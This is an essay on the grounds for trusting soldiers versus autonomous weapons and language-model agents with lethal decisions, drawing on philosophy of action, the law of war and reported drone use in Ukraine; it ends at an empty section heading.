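# Grounds for trusting human and autonomous agents with lethal military decisions

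## Autonomous weapons and what it is to trust

Commanders in war cannot personally make every decision to kill. They delegate most of these decisions to soldiers and now some to weapons that choose their own targets. Delegating such a decision means trusting the soldier or weapon, and that trust needs a ground, which is a feature of the soldier or weapon that leads people to trust it or would justify their trust. According to a common view, people earn trust because they choose for reasons, while machines earn it because a known process makes them behave predictably.

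In one such decision, a soldier at an outpost watches a man crouching at the edge of a road four hundred metres away. It is dusk, and he has something long in his hands. He could be a farmer clearing a drain or a fighter burying a mine. She knows that a mine went off on this stretch last week and that farmers here work late in summer because of the heat. The man has a bicycle with him, which is odd for someone laying mines. He looks up at the outpost and goes on digging. Her orders allow her to fire on anyone laying a mine, but she has to judge whether he is laying one, and she waits.

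Now suppose the decision falls to a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its operator launched it twenty minutes ago, set it to attack people laying mines along this road, and has since lost radio contact. The camera feeds each frame to a classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to sort images into categories. The classifier gives the man by the road a score of 0.87 for "mine-layer". Someone set the threshold for an attack at 0.85 before launch, so the aircraft dives. The bicycle could affect the decision only by changing the score.

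### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The aircraft in this example is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the wording of the US Defense Department's directive on such weapons, which classifies them more by the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets than by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

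A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper falls outside the definition because its crew, however far away, watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. A weapon that needs approval for each attack comes closer. Its software may find the man by the road and propose a strike, but it can't attack until a person agrees. (How much that agreement is worth, and what governments require of it, are separate questions.) A supervised weapon meets the definition because it attacks unless an operator calls it off, so nobody has to act for the attack to go ahead.

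Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that target selection has many stages, and that humans carry out several of them even for a fully autonomous weapon. One of Sari's examples is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that destroys radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build a library of the signals such radars emit, and set how close a match must be. They don't need to know where any radar is. The Harpy then circles over its area, picks up emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The weapon therefore determines which particular radar to destroy, within a category that people chose before launch.

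The expert group that negotiates on these weapons in Geneva has taken a similar view. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group understands the definition to include a weapon that finds its own targets within a category, even though people chose the category. A weapon used against a particular formation that the attackers chose themselves is a different case.

By that test, many so-called AI drones in the news are not autonomous weapons, because a human still chooses the target. Russia and Ukraine both use drones with AI on board, Kakissis (2026) reports for NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. In one widespread use, the pilot locks on to a target and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*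 describes Ukrainian troops working this way, and the Kyiv Independent likens the technique to the focus tracking on a decent camera. According to the newsletter Trench Art, such guidance reached Ukraine's short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and its fixed-wing strike drones in 2026.

Some weapons do choose their own targets. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that a Russian V2U, a strike drone that finds and selects targets itself, was intercepted near Pokrovsk in October 2025. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software, which its makers had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked a target in the final stretch, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental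 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of the tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

Ukraine may have used autonomous drones to kill before Russia did. *Ukraine*, Toggweiler's report for the Swiss site Watson, describes a test in about 2024 in which a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones. That account rests largely on the word of someone in the Ukrainian arms industry. The Russian case is supported by physical evidence, though Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage had to infer the autonomy. In Russian drones of this kind, they found computing modules, code listing the categories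 of object to attack, and no antennas for remote control. The law is well behind these developments, as governments agreed only in November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To trust someone is, at a minimum, to accept being vulnerable to what they do. Philosophers commonly treat trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. The X is easy to forget. A commander may trust the soldier in the outpost to judge whether a man is laying a mine but not to drive the ambulance. The Zaporizhzhia drone had to recognise a propane tank and fly round a building, and it failed at the flying. We can't say whether anyone can trust an autonomous weapon until we specify the task, and probably also the conditions, such as the weather and the state of the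 radio link.

The second place also needs care, because trusting B when B is a weapon may involve trusting the people who built, tested and launched it. In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) expect that once a technology matures, people will mostly trust the system and its provider together.

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". People who rely on something can be disappointed when it fails, but people who trust can be betrayed, or at least let down. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on the job of keeping time for them. They depended on his habits, whereas trust,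 for Baier, means depending on another person's goodwill. So a sentry who falls asleep on watch betrays the people he is guarding, but a motion sensor that fails does not.

Scholars disagree about whether the word "trust" fits machines. Balis and O'Neill start with a concept of trust close to Baier's, which involves vulnerability and possible betrayal. They then broaden it so that positive expectations of an artificial agent's behaviour can be enough, whatever its motives and even if it has none. They also report the objection that it is a mistake to speak of trusting present AI, because it has no intentions or moral agency. In their account, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further and denies that anyone needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures.

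The objectors have a good case about betrayal, but people reasonably rely on parachutes with their lives, and a comrade who could betray you but never would may still be a bad shot. If trust requires goodwill by definition, the weapon is ruled out before anyone has compared its behavior with the soldier's. The broader sense of trust, which requires only accepting the vulnerability, at least lets us ask the same question about both. Betrayal still matters when somebody has died and the survivors want to know who wronged them.

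Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness. Trust is A's attitude toward B, while B is trustworthy when it is able and disposed to do X for those who depend on it. Either can exist without the other. People may trust a swindler who does not deserve it, and a crew may switch off a trustworthy weapon because they dislike it. More trust is therefore not always better. The aim is to trust the decision-makers who merit it and no others.

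Trusting also means giving up some checking. A commander who watches every frame and can stop every shot has little need to trust the shooter. But a commander cannot watch or stop a loitering munition that has lost its radio link, or a patrol on the far side of a hill.

### Who has to trust the decider

Several people depend on the decision about the man by the road, and they need different things from it. The commander needs the decider to follow orders and the law, because a wrong shot can wreck the operation and she may have to answer for it in court. The other soldiers in the outpost will drive that road in the morning and could lose their legs or their lives, so they need the decider to stop real mine-layers. The farmer needs the decider to recognize that he is a farmer, or he will die and his family will lose both him and their livelihood.

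An enemy fighter has no claim to safety while he fights. Once he surrenders, or is too badly wounded to go on, the law protects him, but his life depends on whether the decider notices and holds its fire. The public at home has the least to lose physically, but the killing happens in its name. If the killing is wrongful, the public loses its good reputation and perhaps some of its safety, since the dead man's brothers may take up arms.

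Balis and O'Neill give their own list: operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. All of them are on the side that owns the weapon, which makes sense in a study of how armed forces can adopt AI. The list omits the farmer and the enemy soldier, who never agreed to depend on anyone. It is hard to say whether what they do can count as trusting.

These interests also conflict. Raising the munition's threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 spares more farmers but leaves more mines in the road. The soldiers in the outpost and the farmer are both asking whether they can trust the same machine to do X, but X differs between them, so the answer could be yes for one and no for the other.

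### What the law asks of the decider

Two duties in the law of war shape what the decision-maker is trusted to do. The first, distinction, is the duty to attack only military targets, never civilians or their property. Whether a target is military has a definite answer even when the evidence is poor. For example, a man either is burying a mine or is not. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to treat him as one.

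The same treaty obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Sari stresses in a Lieber Institute article that this duty concerns the particular person or object. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets still has to check whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a civilian van. A machine can do some of this work. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns the features of a target type before the strike and compares its seeker's data with them. These features are only proxies for whether a target is lawful, and some are much more reliable than others. An air-defence radar is a better proxy than a spade because few civilians operate such radars, while many own spades.

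Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the man is a fighter after all, and he is digging ten metres from a house where a family of four is asleep. Distinction now permits the attack. If there is a one in five chance that the blast kills all four, the expected toll is 0.8 deaths. Whether that is excessive depends on what the attack would achieve. If a convoy of forty soldiers will reach the spot in ten minutes and nobody can warn them, stopping him may save many lives. If the army closed the road yesterday and engineers will sweep it tomorrow, the attack gains almost nothing. The camera image would be the same in both cases. Even someone who knew all the facts would still have to weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage, because the law gives no rate for converting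 one into the other.

If the weapon picks the target, humans must do this weighing before activation, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. They must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, so the Committee wants tight limits on target types, area and duration. Sari objects, in the same Lieber Institute article, that there is no particular target yet at activation, so humans can assess neither the harm nor the advantage. He sees three options. The weapon can hand control back to a human, which slows it down and defeats much of its purpose. It can do the weighing itself, which by wide agreement is beyond current systems. Or it can break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property, which makes it noticeably less useful.

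Sari's objection seems right for a weapon used on a road with farmhouses along it. It has much less force for an anti-radar weapon over open sea, where there may be almost nothing to weigh and the Committee's advance limits could be enough. How much judgment people hand over to a weapon therefore depends on where they send it as well as how they build it.

### Why people trust and whether they should

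Someone who asks on what grounds people trust a soldier or a weapon with a lethal decision may want an explanation or a justification. The explanation is psychological, and researchers look for it with experiments and interviews. A justification requires an argument about what qualities would make a decision-maker trustworthy, and evidence that this soldier or weapon has them.

The reason someone trusts an agent may not justify that trust. A commander may trust a soldier at an outpost because she reminds him of himself at her age. She may also be excellent at judging whether men by a roadside are a threat, in which case his trust is well placed but his reason for it is bad. A crew may trust a munition because it made no mistakes in forty trials, all over empty desert. Those trials explain the crew's confidence but do little to justify it over farmland.

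Reasons-based trust rests on what the trusted party values and the considerations it acts on. Process-based trust rests on evidence that a mechanism behaves correctly under known conditions. The common view associates the first with people and the second with machines, and it can likewise be a claim about how people trust or about what justifies trust. If a survey found that nearly everyone trusts soldiers for their values and weapons for their test records, it would not show that good values make soldiers kill fewer civilians. Similarly, a proof that only test records can justify trust in soldiers or weapons would not show that anyone has ever trusted a comrade on that basis.

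## Acting for reasons and being moved by causes

The soldier at the outpost can say that she held her fire because the man had a bicycle and farmers there work late in summer. An engineer can say that the loitering munition dived because the score passed the threshold. People who hold the common view about trust assume that these are different kinds of explanation. Philosophers of action have argued about that difference since the 1950s, and most of them now think that a person's reason for acting is itself a kind of cause.

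### Anscombe's question

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where an answer gives the person's reason for acting. Keshav Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, describes three ways the question can fail to apply. The person may not have known what they were doing. The movement may have been involuntary, like the jerk of the body as someone falls asleep. Or the answer may give only evidence or a cause. In "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled," being startled is the cause of the movement, but it wasn't the speaker's reason for knocking the cup off. A recruit who says "I'm going to miss" because his hands are shaking is making a prediction from evidence, but if he says it because he doesn't want to kill anyone, he is expressing an intention.

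People can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. Suppose the soldier had fired, and the man turned out to be a farmer. She shot the man by the road intentionally and can say why. She did not intentionally shoot a farmer, and if someone asked her why she had shot a farmer, she could only reply that she didn't know he was one. (She might still be to blame for not knowing.)

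For Anscombe, a reason shows why an action made sense from the person's point of view. It is not an event in the mind that sets the body moving. A man who kills in revenge sees his act as harm in return for harm, and that makes the old injury his reason and not just a trigger. On Singh's reading, the reason is part of the action's structure. When I wave to get your attention, I understand my waving as a way to do that, and nothing further has to make my arm rise.

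Anscombe admits that the line between reasons and causes can blur, and gives the example "I put it down because he told me to". Armies drill soldiers to obey quickly, so much of what soldiers do probably falls near that line.

### Davidson's reply

When the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his colleagues were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, and people now often regard the opposite view as obvious.

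He began by saying that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. A man who flips a switch to light the room, for example, wants to light it and believes that flipping the switch will do so. But a person can have both the attitude and the belief, and perform the action, without acting for that reason.

A soldier shoots a man burying a mine. He believes, correctly, that the shot will protect a convoy, and he wants the convoy to be safe. He also recognises the man as the one who killed his friend, and he wants revenge. Either pair of belief and desire would make sense of the shot, yet he may have fired for only one of them. According to Davidson, the reason the soldier acted on is the one that caused him to shoot. Davidson thought that without a causal link nobody could explain the difference between having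 a reason and acting because of it, and that his opponents had no other account.

One objection to treating reasons as causes was that causes imply laws, and there is no law that people with a given reason will act on it. Davidson agreed that we have no such law and can't expect to refine our rough generalisations into one, because reasons compete and we can't infer much about which will prevail from knowing one of them. He denied that this mattered, since we can see that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. But if he is right, a commander may know exactly why a soldier held her fire last week and still be poorly placed to predict what she will do next week.

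Davidson himself raised a more awkward problem with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. So a reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson and his successors have struggled to say what the right way is. Anscombe replied that any causal link they could identify would be a wrong one, since we could still ask whether the man acted for the sake of the end. Her own view may face a similar problem, since Singh notes that at least one philosopher has described one for accounts that do without causes.

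A soldier's actions have causes, as a machine's do, whether or not her reasons are among them. If Davidson is right, the soldier's reasons are among the causes of her shot. On Anscombe's view reasons are not causes, but the soldier's finger still does not move without nerves and muscles. Saying that a machine only did what its causes made it do therefore does not distinguish it from a soldier. The two might differ instead in the kind of cause at work or the kind of explanation that fits.

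### Other ways to draw the contrast

Daniel Dennett's version concerns prediction. People who take what he called the design stance predict that a thing will do what it was built to do, for example that an alarm clock will ring at seven because someone set it for seven. People who take the intentional stance work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. People predict each other this way, and chess programs too, because nobody can trace the code in the time allowed for a move. Dennett thought that if the intentional stance predicts a thing's behavior reliably and in enough detail, there is no further question about whether the thing really has beliefs. Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs mean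 anything to the system itself.

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take to other people. We normally take a participant attitude, in which we resent, thank and forgive people because their intentions towards us matter to us. We can also take an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. We take this attitude to people who are severely deranged, and we can take it to anyone for a while, sometimes just to rest from the strain of being involved. Neither attitude depends on how predictable the other person is, so a husband can resent what his wife does even if he can predict all of it.

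In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza locate the control that makes someone responsible in the mechanism that produces the action, which might be deliberation, habit or a reflex. They test a mechanism by holding it fixed and asking what it would do if the reasons were different. A person acting from it must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons. The person must also be able to act on reasons, but for this it is enough that some sufficient reason would have moved them to act differently. Finally, the mechanism must be the person's own, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) interprets as the person understanding and accepting it.

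A mechanism can pass this test even if every step in it has a cause. The degree to which it passes can vary with how many kinds of reason it recognises. *Human-controllable AI* describes how the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later adapted the idea to machines. They require a system to respond to the moral reasons of the humans who control it, which it might do without having reasons of its own.

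### From a startled soldier to a language model

A soldier has been awake for thirty hours. A door bangs behind him, he panics, and his rifle goes off. As in Anscombe's cup example, the noise caused his action without giving him a reason for it. Facts about fatigue, startle reflexes and trigger weights would predict the shot better than his beliefs and values would. The same reflex would have set off the rifle whoever had opened the door. His comrades may say that he wasn't himself, put their resentment aside and send him to bed, and the next day they will probably treat him as one of them again.

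A panicked soldier sometimes fires by reflex and sometimes for a reason. If he turns, sees a figure, takes it for an attacker and fires to save his life, he has a reason and can state it. He still responds to reasons, but to very few besides the threat. If we trust a soldier because of his reasons, that trust therefore covers only the shots he fires because of them, and tired, frightened soldiers also fire shots that don't come from those reasons.

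Suppose a soldier has strict orders to fire at anyone who crosses the wire after dark. Ross Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, describes a South Korean sentry robot that decides whether to shoot by a similar rule, such as whether a person has crossed a line. He calls such weapons automatic, because nothing evaluates the decision between stimulus and response. The soldier and the robot could behave identically every night for a year, and the design stance would predict both. But suppose a child wanders up to the wire. If the soldier would hold his fire, the order was only one of the reasons he was acting on. If he would shoot, he behaves just like the robot but, unlike the robot, he knows that it is a child and that this is a reason not to shoot. The child's mother can therefore resent him, whereas if the robot fired, she would have to direct her anger at the people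 who installed it.

Anscombe's *Intention* discusses an excuse similar to "I was only following orders." A man pumps water into a house, knowing the water is poisoned, and says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe observes that this isn't the kind of answer that would make the poisoning intentional. She then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions were just by saying so.

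A pilot might take the intentional stance towards a simple heat-seeking missile by saying that it "thinks" the flare is his engine, and this description is useful in a dogfight. But someone who knows how the seeker steers towards heat can predict everything the pilot can and more, so attributing beliefs and desires to the missile adds nothing to the prediction. The missile adjusts to changes in heat but not to the news that the aircraft is an airliner. It also can't answer the question "Why?", but that can't be decisive, because neither can a cat stalking a bird, and Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions. The better evidence that the cat has intentions is how much it takes into account. For example, it may give up the hunt because a dog has appeared.

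The munition's target classifier is harder to describe, because nobody wrote its rule. Engineers chose the pictures, the labels and the training goal, and training then adjusted a huge number of parameters. The engineers know what the classifier is for but may not know which features of a picture it uses, so they have to predict its behavior from test results.

The system's internal states may still represent things. The AI philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner set out conditions for this in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). The state must carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information in producing its output. The state must also have the job of tracking that feature, which it can acquire through training. Without that job, the state could never be wrong about the feature. Keshet remarks that a thermometer with a false reading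 is only malfunctioning, not mistaken. By Millière and Buckner's conditions, though, the score of 0.87 might be part of a real mistake about a farmer.

Even so, whoever set the classifier's threshold did the weighing before anyone had seen this man. The classifier itself doesn't weigh anything, and its only input is the picture.

Suppose instead that the aircraft carries an agent built on a language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. It receives a description of the scene, its orders and the radio log. It writes that people who lay mines rarely bring bicycles and that the road is closed, so waiting carries little risk, and it holds its fire. If asked why, it answers, and if told that a convoy is ten minutes away, it may change both its answer and its decision. Nobody could predict this from a wiring diagram, and *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* calls Dennett's stance "practically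 indispensable" for evaluating such systems by their behaviour. It is an empirical question, as it is with people, whether the reasons it writes down are the ones that produced the decision. Of all these machines, it looks most like the soldier at the outpost.

### Do language models act for reasons?

Keshet thinks the likeness is superficial. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action, which it can do only if its thoughts mean something to it and it can treat its actions as its own. He says the kind of model behind today's chatbots meets neither condition. Such models learn to predict the next word or fragment of text, then draw each one from a set of probabilities, so a different answer on a second run reflects a different draw rather than a change of mind. Some models write out several lines of reasoning and pick one by likelihood,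 consistency or an outside score, but Keshet denies that this amounts to recognising one reason as better than another. He adds that a model may produce a claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A review of the wider literature, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also finds no strong evidence that these systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

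Part of this case rests on what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Training rewarded the model for predicting text, but it doesn't follow that predicting text is all the trained model does. Similarly, natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, but some of their descendants do geometry. Keshet also describes training as if sampling came only afterwards, but developers now train many models further on answers the models sampled themselves, rewarding answers that get a problem right or follow instructions. The example about promises doesn't persuade me much either, given how people behave. In *Representation and Agency*, Nicholas Shea calls substantial incoherence normal in human action, though he also thinks complex agents need some mechanism to stop their actions from undermining one another.

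Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a separate program could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered that activity to flip a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. This is close to Davidson's requirement that a belief bear on the action and help to cause it. But it is only half of a reason, because Davidson also required an attitude in favour of the action. Later work also suggests that the model relies more on a patchwork of local rules, some of them in conflict, than on one consistent picture of the board.

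Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position. They think that language models represent the world, and they find hints of planning in how models play games, but they leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in work that Millière and Buckner discuss, go much further. They start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. Answering is an action that involves intentions and beliefs, they argue, so anyone who grants that a chatbot answers should grant that it has both. A sceptic can reply that the chatbot only produces text that serves us as an answer, but then has to explain why we accept the same observation about a stranger.

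Whether language models reason depends largely on how demanding a notion of reasoning one adopts. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers something must take her premises to support her conclusion. Millière and Buckner consider the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on views like this. The case looks better on views that require only general procedures that work the same way whatever the subject. Millière and Buckner also warn against reading too much into the reasoning that models write out, because the validity of the written steps can have little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models have done better after training on nonsensical steps.

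It also matters whose goal a system is pursuing. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many language-model agents arguably pass this test, but most of them get their goals from designers, and Butlin thinks they lack desires in the fuller, human sense. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies Davidson's distinction here. A goal may make sense of what a model does without being the model's own goal or driving its behaviour. If someone put the goal into the prompt, the prompt and the training may already explain everything the model does. According to the paper, no known experiment settles the matter.

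I think this demand is fair, but it is hard to state without also excluding the soldier, whose orders, training and upbringing all came from outside her. She can, however, examine what others have taught her and accept it as her own or reject it. Nobody has shown that a language model can do that. It is much easier to show that a model changes its decisions sensibly when the relevant facts change, and testers can measure how far it does so. A language-model agent may well be fairly reasons-responsive, then, without being something anyone could sensibly blame.

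### Two arguments about lethal decisions

Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to judgement. In *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare*, Nayef Al-Rodhan sets out the view that compassion and empathy are irreplaceable in war because they can change what a soldier does. He also points to what Aristotle called phronesis, the practical wisdom to apply the right virtue at the right time, which military training is supposed to develop for unforeseen situations.

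1. Some decisions to kill require weighing considerations that no rule ranks in advance.
2. Only an agent that acts for reasons can weigh considerations.
3. Machines do not act for reasons.
4. So machines cannot make these decisions in the way they require.
5. Nobody should trust a decider with a decision that it cannot make in the way the decision requires.
6. So nobody should trust machines with these decisions.

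The word "some" limits the conclusion to decisions that involve weighing considerations, such as judgements of proportionality. The claim that machines do not act for reasons is harder to defend now than when the machines were homing missiles. Bellaby offers opponents the fallback argument that a machine able to reflect critically on its instructions might reject them, which would make it too unpredictable to use as a weapon. But armies already use soldiers, who can also reject their instructions.

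The difficulty is in premise 2, because "weigh" can mean two things. It may mean reaching verdicts that vary as they should with the considerations. In that sense, whether a machine can weigh is a matter for testing, and nobody can rule it out by definition. "Weigh" may also mean appreciating the considerations as reasons, with some sense of what is at stake. Premise 2 is then close to true by definition, but premise 1 needs more support. If a machine that appreciated nothing would spare the farmer in exactly the cases in which a good soldier would, a defender of premise 1 has to explain why the decision requires more than that. One possible explanation is that the reasons behind a killing can make it wrong even when the target is lawful, but that claim needs its own argument.

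Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to start from how soldiers behave in practice. Al-Rodhan reports their claim that robots don't tire and are free of the emotions and stress that have led soldiers to break the rules of war. He also quotes the US Defense Department's requirement that autonomous weapons be rigorously tested. Their argument, which I'll call the argument from error rates, can go like this.

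1. What matters most in handing over a lethal decision is how often the decider will kill wrongly.
2. The best evidence of this is how it behaves in many trials under conditions like those it will face.
3. A machine can go through a great many such trials, and the process that passed them is the one that goes to war.
4. A person's reasons give no comparable evidence, because knowing them doesn't allow anyone to predict reliably what the person will do.
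5. So a tested process gives better evidence about wrongful killing than anyone's reasons do.
6. So a tested process is the better ground for trusting a decider with lethal decisions.

Davidson's point about laws gives premise 4 some support. But soldiers have track records too, since a commander can count their mistakes on exercises and patrols. The argument therefore favours track records over character, and it favours machines only in so far as they are easier to test. Reasons are also a better guide than test records in situations that nobody has rehearsed. If I know that a soldier cares a great deal about not killing farmers, I have some ground for expecting her to spare one in such a situation. A machine's test record gives me almost no ground for expecting it to do the same.

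Testers also need to know which decisions are right before they can count the wrong ones. This is manageable for distinction, because they know which people in the trial are playing farmers. For proportionality, somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage to decide which strikes would be excessive, so the test still depends on human judgement. I don't think this defeats the argument, because examiners can be well rested and take a week over a case that a soldier has to decide in seconds.

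The two arguments conflict when a machine does well on such a test. Suppose experienced officers judge ten thousand recorded incidents without time pressure, and a language-model agent agrees with them in 97 per cent of cases, while soldiers under pressure agree in 90 per cent. If the machine's mistakes are no worse than the soldiers', and the next war resembles the recordings, the argument from error rates favours giving the machine the decision. Anyone who still objects that the machine can't weigh reasons has to explain what the farmer loses if the machine correctly spares him without caring whether he lives.

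## How soldiers trust comrades and how they trust equipment

A soldier trusts her rifle because it has fired whenever she pulled the trigger and because she cleaned it this morning. She trusts the man beside her partly because he shoots well, but also because she knows what he cares about and expects him to act on it in situations nobody planned for. Heather Roff and David Danks argue in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* and in a 2018 article, "Trust but Verify", that an autonomous weapon falls between the rifle and the comrade.

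They had in mind a more capable machine than the loitering munition over the road, one that notices when its situation has changed and plans beyond its immediate task. They thought such machines would probably exist in the near future.

### Knowing what and knowing why

Roff and Danks call trust "thin" when it rests on knowing what the trusted party will do, and "thick" when it rests on knowing why that party acts. Thin trust works only in familiar conditions, while thick trust can carry over to conditions nobody has met before. Thin trust is close to process-based trust, and thick trust is close to reasons-based trust. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2017) says he trusts his computer because he knows how it will behave, including when it will break down. His wife sometimes surprises him, but he trusts her because he understands her beliefs, values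 and personality.

The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Soldiers can trust something in battle only if they know what it will do or why it acts as it does.
2. An autonomous weapon adapts to its surroundings, so soldiers often can't know what it will do.
3. It has no human beliefs, desires or values, so soldiers are unlikely to know why it acts as it does.
4. So soldiers are unlikely to be able to trust an autonomous weapon, and more autonomy makes a weapon harder to trust.

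Thin trust is enough for ordinary equipment. A truck's behaviour has only mechanical causes, and the driver can leave those to the mechanics. Comrades need thick trust because battles change quickly and no training can cover everything. Suppose a soldier and her comrade are guarding a footbridge when a family arrives with a handcart. He goes down to search it, out of her sight. No drill covers this exact situation, but she knows that he is gentle with civilians and careful about bombs, so she trusts him to handle it.

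Danks cites AlphaGo to support the claim that autonomy undermines predictability. The program won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that no human would have played. People want autonomous machines partly for such surprises, but being surprised by a machine means having failed to predict its behaviour.

Danks also explains why it is hard to learn a machine's reasons by watching it. We work out other people's reasons by assuming that they think roughly as we do. When a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car might recognise only an obstacle and swerve round it without slowing. A passenger who had watched the car drive politely for a month and concluded that it was careful about children would have been wrong.

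Some evidence suggests that people trust machines less as autonomy increases. In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt asked more than 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen whether they would deploy with robots on a combat mission (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). When a human controlled every function, 3.3 per cent were at all unwilling. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas, 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt report that a majority would not deploy with a fully autonomous weapon, but their breakdown by service suggests that slightly under half were unwilling (42 per cent in the navy, 48 in the army and 50 in the air force).

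Roff and Danks would predict this trend, but the more autonomous robots in the survey also had more power to use force, so the cadets may have been reacting to that. The survey also doesn't show that the cadets were bothered by not knowing the robot's reasons. The risks they most often rated as important concerned accuracy and safety, which people also worry about in ordinary equipment.

### Do soldiers know their comrades' reasons?

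Armies often describe trust between comrades in terms that could also apply to equipment. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) discusses mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to decide how. Mission command depends on trust because the commander often won't be there, and the paper describes this trust as shared confidence that comes from demonstrated reliability and competence. A captain could have that confidence in a lieutenant after six good exercises without knowing much about what the lieutenant values.

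Soldiers also trust people they have never met. A patrol under fire may ask a pilot to drop a bomb three hundred metres away without knowing the pilot's name, habits or character. The soldiers are relying on the air force's selection and training, so their trust in the pilot is largely process-based. But they also assume that the pilot doesn't want to kill them and would hesitate if the coordinates were their own position. Trust in a stranger therefore also draws on some knowledge of the stranger's reasons, though only those that nearly everyone has.

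Between close comrades, habits and reasons are hard to separate. Suppose a sergeant knows that one of his men always checks the corners of a room before the middle. He can't infer from this how the man will treat a prisoner. He also knows that the man won't abandon anyone who is hurt. He learned this by watching too, but he can extend it to cases he has never seen, such as a wounded enemy or a child under a collapsed wall, because he takes what he saw as concern for the injured and not just as a set of movements.

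Roff and Danks therefore seem right that trust in unrehearsed situations takes more than a record of past behaviour, though it may not take knowledge of human beliefs and desires. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that people need to understand what a system prioritises before they can judge how it will behave in new circumstances. Testers could learn something about a machine's priorities by giving it cases in which its aims conflict.

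Observers can easily draw the wrong lesson from a machine's behaviour. An engineer who has watched a classifier identify three wounded soldiers has to wonder whether it was really responding to the colour of their bandages. A sergeant who has seen a man help three wounded comrades doesn't wonder this, because shared human nature rules out many odd explanations for a comrade's behaviour that remain possible for a machine's.

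When Danks wrote, machine learning had, as he noted, made enormous gains by not requiring machines to work in human-like ways. Language-model agents can now explain their actions in words that soldiers understand, so soldiers may be able to find out why a machine acts, if its explanations are true. But the familiar words also make it easier to assume that the machine has concerns it doesn't have.

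### Surprising means and predictable limits

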